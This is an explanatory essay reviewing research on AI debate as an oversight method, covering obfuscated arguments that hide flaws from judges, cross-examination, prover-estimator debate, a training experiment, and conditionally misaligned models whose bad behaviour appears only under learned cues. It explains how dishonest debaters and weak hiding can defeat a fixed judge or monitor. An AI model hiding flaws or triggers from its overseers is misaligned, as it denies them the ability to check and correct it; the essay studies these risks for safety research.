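*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) gives the example of a model that submits a large change to a program. Its opponent claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first model defends the function by tracing it line by line, and the opponent objects to a line that calls a software library. The first model cites the library's documentation, and the opponent replies that the live system runs a different version. The judge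 then only has to look up the version number.

If each round breaks a claim into ten smaller ones, six rounds reduce a million-step argument to a single step. In theory, a judge with modest resources could settle any problem in PSPACE this way, which covers every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. But the proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so the honest one always knows which part to attack.

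### A flaw that neither debater can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports tests of debate with people as debaters and judges. It concludes that a dishonest debater can often build an obfuscated argument, and illustrates the problem with RSA-2048, the number from Christiano's earlier example.

Suppose the question is whether RSA-2048 has prime factors. The honest debater runs a standard test that can show a number isn't prime without finding its factors. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains one. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which. With 1,000 ranges in each round, always picking the right one would reveal the smaller factor after about 103 rounds, and nobody knows how to find that factor.

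Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate. The honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than testing whether a number is prime. The judge would then understand why nobody had found the error in the dishonest argument, and could learn to distrust arguments of this kind.

The physics debates are more worrying, because the dishonest arguments didn't look suspicious. The questions were about things like icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. The judges had passed a test of critical reasoning but had got at least one easy physics question wrong, so they couldn't just work out the answers themselves. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying, without using any cryptography.

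A formal-logic version shows how the flaw becomes hard to find. A false conclusion rests on two claims, exactly one of which is false, and it is equally likely to be either. The debater supports each claim with two more in the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, each with a 1 in 1,024 chance of being false, and the debater never has to know which one is.

Honest arguments in the physics debates looked much the same. Two of them already had around 30 steps when less than half the argument had been written out. To side with the honest debater, judges often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step, which Barnes and Christiano think is probably too much to ask. Even if each of 30 independent steps has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is only 74%.

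This evidence comes from the experience of a small group of researchers and contractors. A reader asked whether other experts could find the flaws, and was told that nobody had tested this systematically. AI debaters might also be better than people at building such arguments, or at finding the flaws in them.

### Ten checks in a thousand

As in the earlier example, a judge who checks ten random steps of a thousand-step argument has a 1% chance of catching a single false step. The rest of the time, the judge sees ten correct steps, as in an honest argument.

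The judge therefore learns almost nothing from seeing ten correct steps. A judge who initially thought the argument equally likely to be flawed or sound should still put the chance of a flaw at 0.495/0.995, or 49.7%. Even 900 correct steps would reduce it only to about 9%. Debate also becomes a poor way to train honesty, because a model that argued like this would lose about one debate in a hundred and be rewarded in the other 99.

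If 100 of the 1,000 steps were false, ten checks would catch at least one false step about 65% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search or if overturning it would take many errors.

That is a serious limit, because developers could then skip the debate. They could have both debaters write out their arguments in full and use a model trained to imitate a human judge to check every step. Many true conclusions have no argument short enough to check this way. A physicist may be justifiably 90% confident of an answer based on concepts and instincts built up over years, but spelling out the reasons in steps a layperson can check might take an enormous amount of text.

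### Why questioning a copy doesn't help

Barnes and Christiano had already found a remedy for a simpler trick, in which a debater makes an ambiguous statement and later claims whichever meaning is more convenient. Under *cross-examination*, the organisers save a copy of the debater when it makes the statement. The opponent can question this copy later, and the copy doesn't know which part of the argument the debate has since pursued. The debater must either settle on one meaning in advance or risk contradicting its copy. In the human experiments, where debaters couldn't be copied, one substitute was a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that point.

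Cross-examination brings out what a debater knows or has already decided. It fails against an obfuscated argument because neither the debater nor its copies know where the flaw is. An opponent could question a thousand copies, each about a different step, and every copy could defend its step without contradicting the others, even though one of the steps is wrong. A developer can decode a hidden message by running a copy of its intended recipient, but running copies of the debater would not reveal the flaw.

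*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explores a stronger kind of questioning. The honest debater multiplies two primes of its own choosing and asks a fresh copy of its opponent whether the product has a factor in a certain range. The debater knows the answer, so it can catch a copy that only pretends to know. If the copy admits it can't tell, the judge has some reason to doubt that the opponent knew the answers either.

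This works only if the invented problem looks exactly like the ones in the debate. For some problems based on cryptographic hash functions, inventing an example with a known answer is infeasible. The proposal also needs to define when two problems are similar enough that failure on one is evidence about the other, and its authors acknowledged that they had no useful definition.

### Whether such arguments are rare

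One reader of that proposal suggested that debaters may be able to build obfuscated arguments only in certain circumstances, which people could learn to recognise. Such an argument has to spread the chance of error over many steps, which is easy with factoring but may be hard in many other subjects, and people may know that it is hard. For example, someone who lies about what a foreign sentence means may soon contradict other facts about the language.

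According to the reply, mild obfuscation is common in tasks such as finding the best design, where a debater can offer its best answer so far while knowing that more work might turn up a better one. An opponent with more computing time can often win, so developers can check whether the result changes when they give one side more resources. Factoring is a severe case because there is almost nothing between having no idea what the factors are and knowing them. To dismiss the severe cases, someone would need to show that gaps this wide arise only in problems with extra structure that an honest debater could use.

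The physics debates are some evidence against the reader's suggestion, because they didn't involve number theory and the tactic worked on every question. But they don't show how well the flaws were hidden. A better physicist, or the same one with another week, might have found them.

### Rewarding doubt instead of discovery

Brown-Cohen and colleagues tried to solve the problem by giving the second debater an easier job. In *prover-estimator debate*, it doesn't have to find the flaw and only has to express a reasonable amount of doubt. The debate runs as follows:

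1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives its own probability that the answer is yes.
2. The prover breaks its argument into smaller claims.
3. The estimator gives a probability that each claim is true, taking into account the answers to the earlier ones.
4. The prover chooses one claim to break down further and predicts whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
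5. This continues until a claim is simple enough for the human judge, who decides whether it is true.

The prover gains points if it correctly predicts the direction of the estimator's error, and it gains more when the error is larger. If it predicts the wrong direction, it loses points. The number of points at stake increases each round, so an honest prover that loses points early can recover them when the estimator's outputs finally contradict each other or the judge.

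A dishonest prover gains almost nothing from a flaw it can't locate. Suppose it divides its argument into 1,000 claims, one of which is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator knows which. The estimator can give each claim a 0.1% chance of being false. The prover will almost certainly choose a true claim, so the estimator is off by only 0.001. If the prover does the same in the next round, the error falls to about one in a million.

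The main theorem has two parts. Write n for the length of the question in bits, and ε for a tolerance that the stability condition uses. If an honest prover can answer every claim in its argument, and the argument is stable, then its average reward is at least

(1 − ε)/n

against any estimator. Against any prover, honest or not, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average reward to at most

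P(correct)/n + η,

where P(correct) is how often the prover's answer is right and η is a margin that shrinks as the estimator gets more computing power. A prover that is right half the time can therefore earn only about half as much as an honest one. If suitable arguments exist for nearly all the questions, training that reaches the equilibrium of this game will produce a prover that is right more than 1 − 4ε of the time. With an ε of 0.01, that is 96%.

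An argument is *stable* if small changes in the probabilities of its smaller claims change the main claim's probability by even less. Formally, it is (ε, ρ)-stable if changing each smaller claim's probability by less than ε always changes the main claim's by less than ρε, where ρ is below 1. The theorem uses ρ = ½.

For example, suppose an argument rests on three true claims, and the estimator lowers the probability of each from 100% to just above 90%. The conclusion's probability falls to about 73% (0.9³) if it requires all three claims, but only to about 97% if it requires any two. With a tolerance of 10 percentage points, the conclusion's probability must fall by less than 5 points, so only the argument that requires two claims passes.

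An honest 1,000-step argument in which every step is essential is therefore unstable, and the prover may get no credit for it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues stress that this makes the protocol less useful but no less safe, because the limit on a dishonest prover's reward doesn't depend on stability. They also show how to make an argument stable by replacing each essential claim with a majority vote over several independent pieces of evidence. Safety then depends on the evidence being independent, which the protocol can't check. For example, a vote among five studies that all used the same faulty dataset would be no more reliable than one of those studies.

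Barnes was impressed by the technical work in Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) but said, in the discussion of the paper, that it shouldn't greatly change anyone's view of the problem. A judge could always stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but the difficulty was doing this without also rejecting honest arguments that look the same. She doesn't think the protocol solves the original examples. Her objection seems right for the physics debates, where honest arguments had many essential steps. The protocol is still better than ignoring every suspect argument, because it credits honest arguments that have enough independent support.

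The guarantee is also some way from practical use. The bound on the estimator's size includes a factor of 2^(2q), where q is the number of claims in each round. This factor is about a million for 10 claims and about 10³⁰ for 50. A real estimator might be much smaller, but the proof doesn't provide a way to train one. It uses a procedure that nobody could run to show that a suitable estimator exists, since each step requires the true answers. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) questions assumptions behind debate in general, including that both models have the same computing ability and that training gives them the right incentives.

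### The protocol with trained models

In *When Debate Fails*, a paper for a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play this game with reading-comprehension questions about long passages. Both players began as copies of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and a stronger commercial model stood in for the human judge. They trained the estimator after every batch of debates to give more accurate probabilities, and trained the prover with reinforcement learning after every fifth batch.

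Neither player learned its role. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and it behaved much like the original model. In a sample debate from a 3-billion-parameter version, the prover's smaller claims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% throughout. An 8-billion-parameter version did no better after 120 rounds of training.

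Guan and Hou conclude that the theory's assumptions didn't hold. The estimator didn't give accurate probabilities, the arguments weren't stable, the prover didn't learn to exploit the estimator's mistakes, and the judge's verdicts were noisy. They don't think this refutes the protocol. They describe the failure as structural and not simply a result of using small models, but their experiment can't establish that. They tested no model above 8 billion parameters, kept the debates shallow and included no deliberately obfuscated arguments, so they didn't test the protocol on the problem it was meant to solve.

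The result does show that a game can have an honest equilibrium that ordinary training fails to reach. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) therefore argues that research on supervising advanced AI should focus on what models can learn as well as what a judge can verify in principle.

### Triggers that nobody designed

Ordinary training can also hide bad behaviour without cryptography. Earlier research found that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code may start giving harmful or deceptive answers on unrelated subjects, an effect known as *emergent misalignment*. Developers can try to prevent this by mixing harmless examples into the training data or by training on them afterwards. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that models trained this way could pass the usual tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembled the bad training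 data.

In the main experiments, the cue was an instruction to format the answer as Python code, although the questions had nothing to do with programming. In another experiment, the models learned from ordinary recipes mixed with fish recipes that contained poison, and the cue was a mention of fish or the sea.

| Model | Training | Bad answers with the cue | Bad answers without it |
|---|---|---|---|
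| GPT-4o | 20% insecure code, 80% harmless conversations | 22.3% | Below 0.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% insecure code, 80% harmless conversations | 31.2% | Below 2.1% |
| GPT-4o | Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless conversations | 0.41% | About a tenth as many |
| GPT-4o | 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% ordinary recipes | 8.7% on a question about a fishing trip | 0% on the same question about a road trip |

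Dubiński and colleagues saw similar effects with insecure code in another model, DeepSeek-V3.1. The researchers chose the harmful data but did not design these triggers. The models learned to associate the behaviour with its original context. This is closer than anything in the cryptographic proofs to a backdoor arising from ordinary training.

But people can find these triggers. The researchers found them by writing prompts that resembled the training data, and a developer with the same data could do the same. A tester could also just sample many answers. At a rate of 0.41%, about 730 answers would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad one, and even without the cue, about 7,300 would probably be enough. But no feasible number of random prompts would reveal a trigger that required a valid digital signature.

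Finding the triggers may still be difficult in practice. Dubiński and colleagues point out that a tester who doesn't know about the bad data is unlikely to guess the right cue. Some cues were surprising. In one experiment, researchers trained a model with an instruction to adopt unexpected characters when roleplaying. Later, telling the model never to adopt such characters triggered the same unwanted behaviour.

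GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is also harder to monitor than its predecessor's, although OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports no evidence that it is steganographic.

### What a better judge can find

With a hundred times more effort, the judge in the earlier example could check all 1,000 steps instead of ten and would be certain to find the false one. Against a 128-bit key, the same increase in effort helps only as much as shortening the key by fewer than seven bits. A better judge can therefore overcome weak hiding, but not cryptographic hiding unless the assumption behind it is false.

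Changing the rules can also make a judge more accurate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes experiments in which judges were more accurate when two debaters argued for opposing answers than when they heard from only one adviser, who had to defend the wrong answer half the time. When the advisers were people, many of the judges' mistakes came from the adviser obscuring relevant evidence, some of which an opponent could bring out.

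An argument can sometimes contain a flaw as hard to find as a cryptographic secret, even when nobody has a key. In the RSA-2048 example, a judge who examined every step might still not know which one was false, but could reject the argument by using the test for primes. An overseer looking for a cryptographic trigger in a model has no such test, because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears.

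Weak hiding may be enough for a model that only needs to fool today's judge. Training against a fixed monitor also favours the easiest disguise that works, so overseers are likely to encounter weak hiding first. A better judge would then help only if it arrived before the hidden flaw caused permanent damage. For example, if developers hold a flawed research proposal and check it again next year, they can correct the mistake and retrain the model that wrote it.
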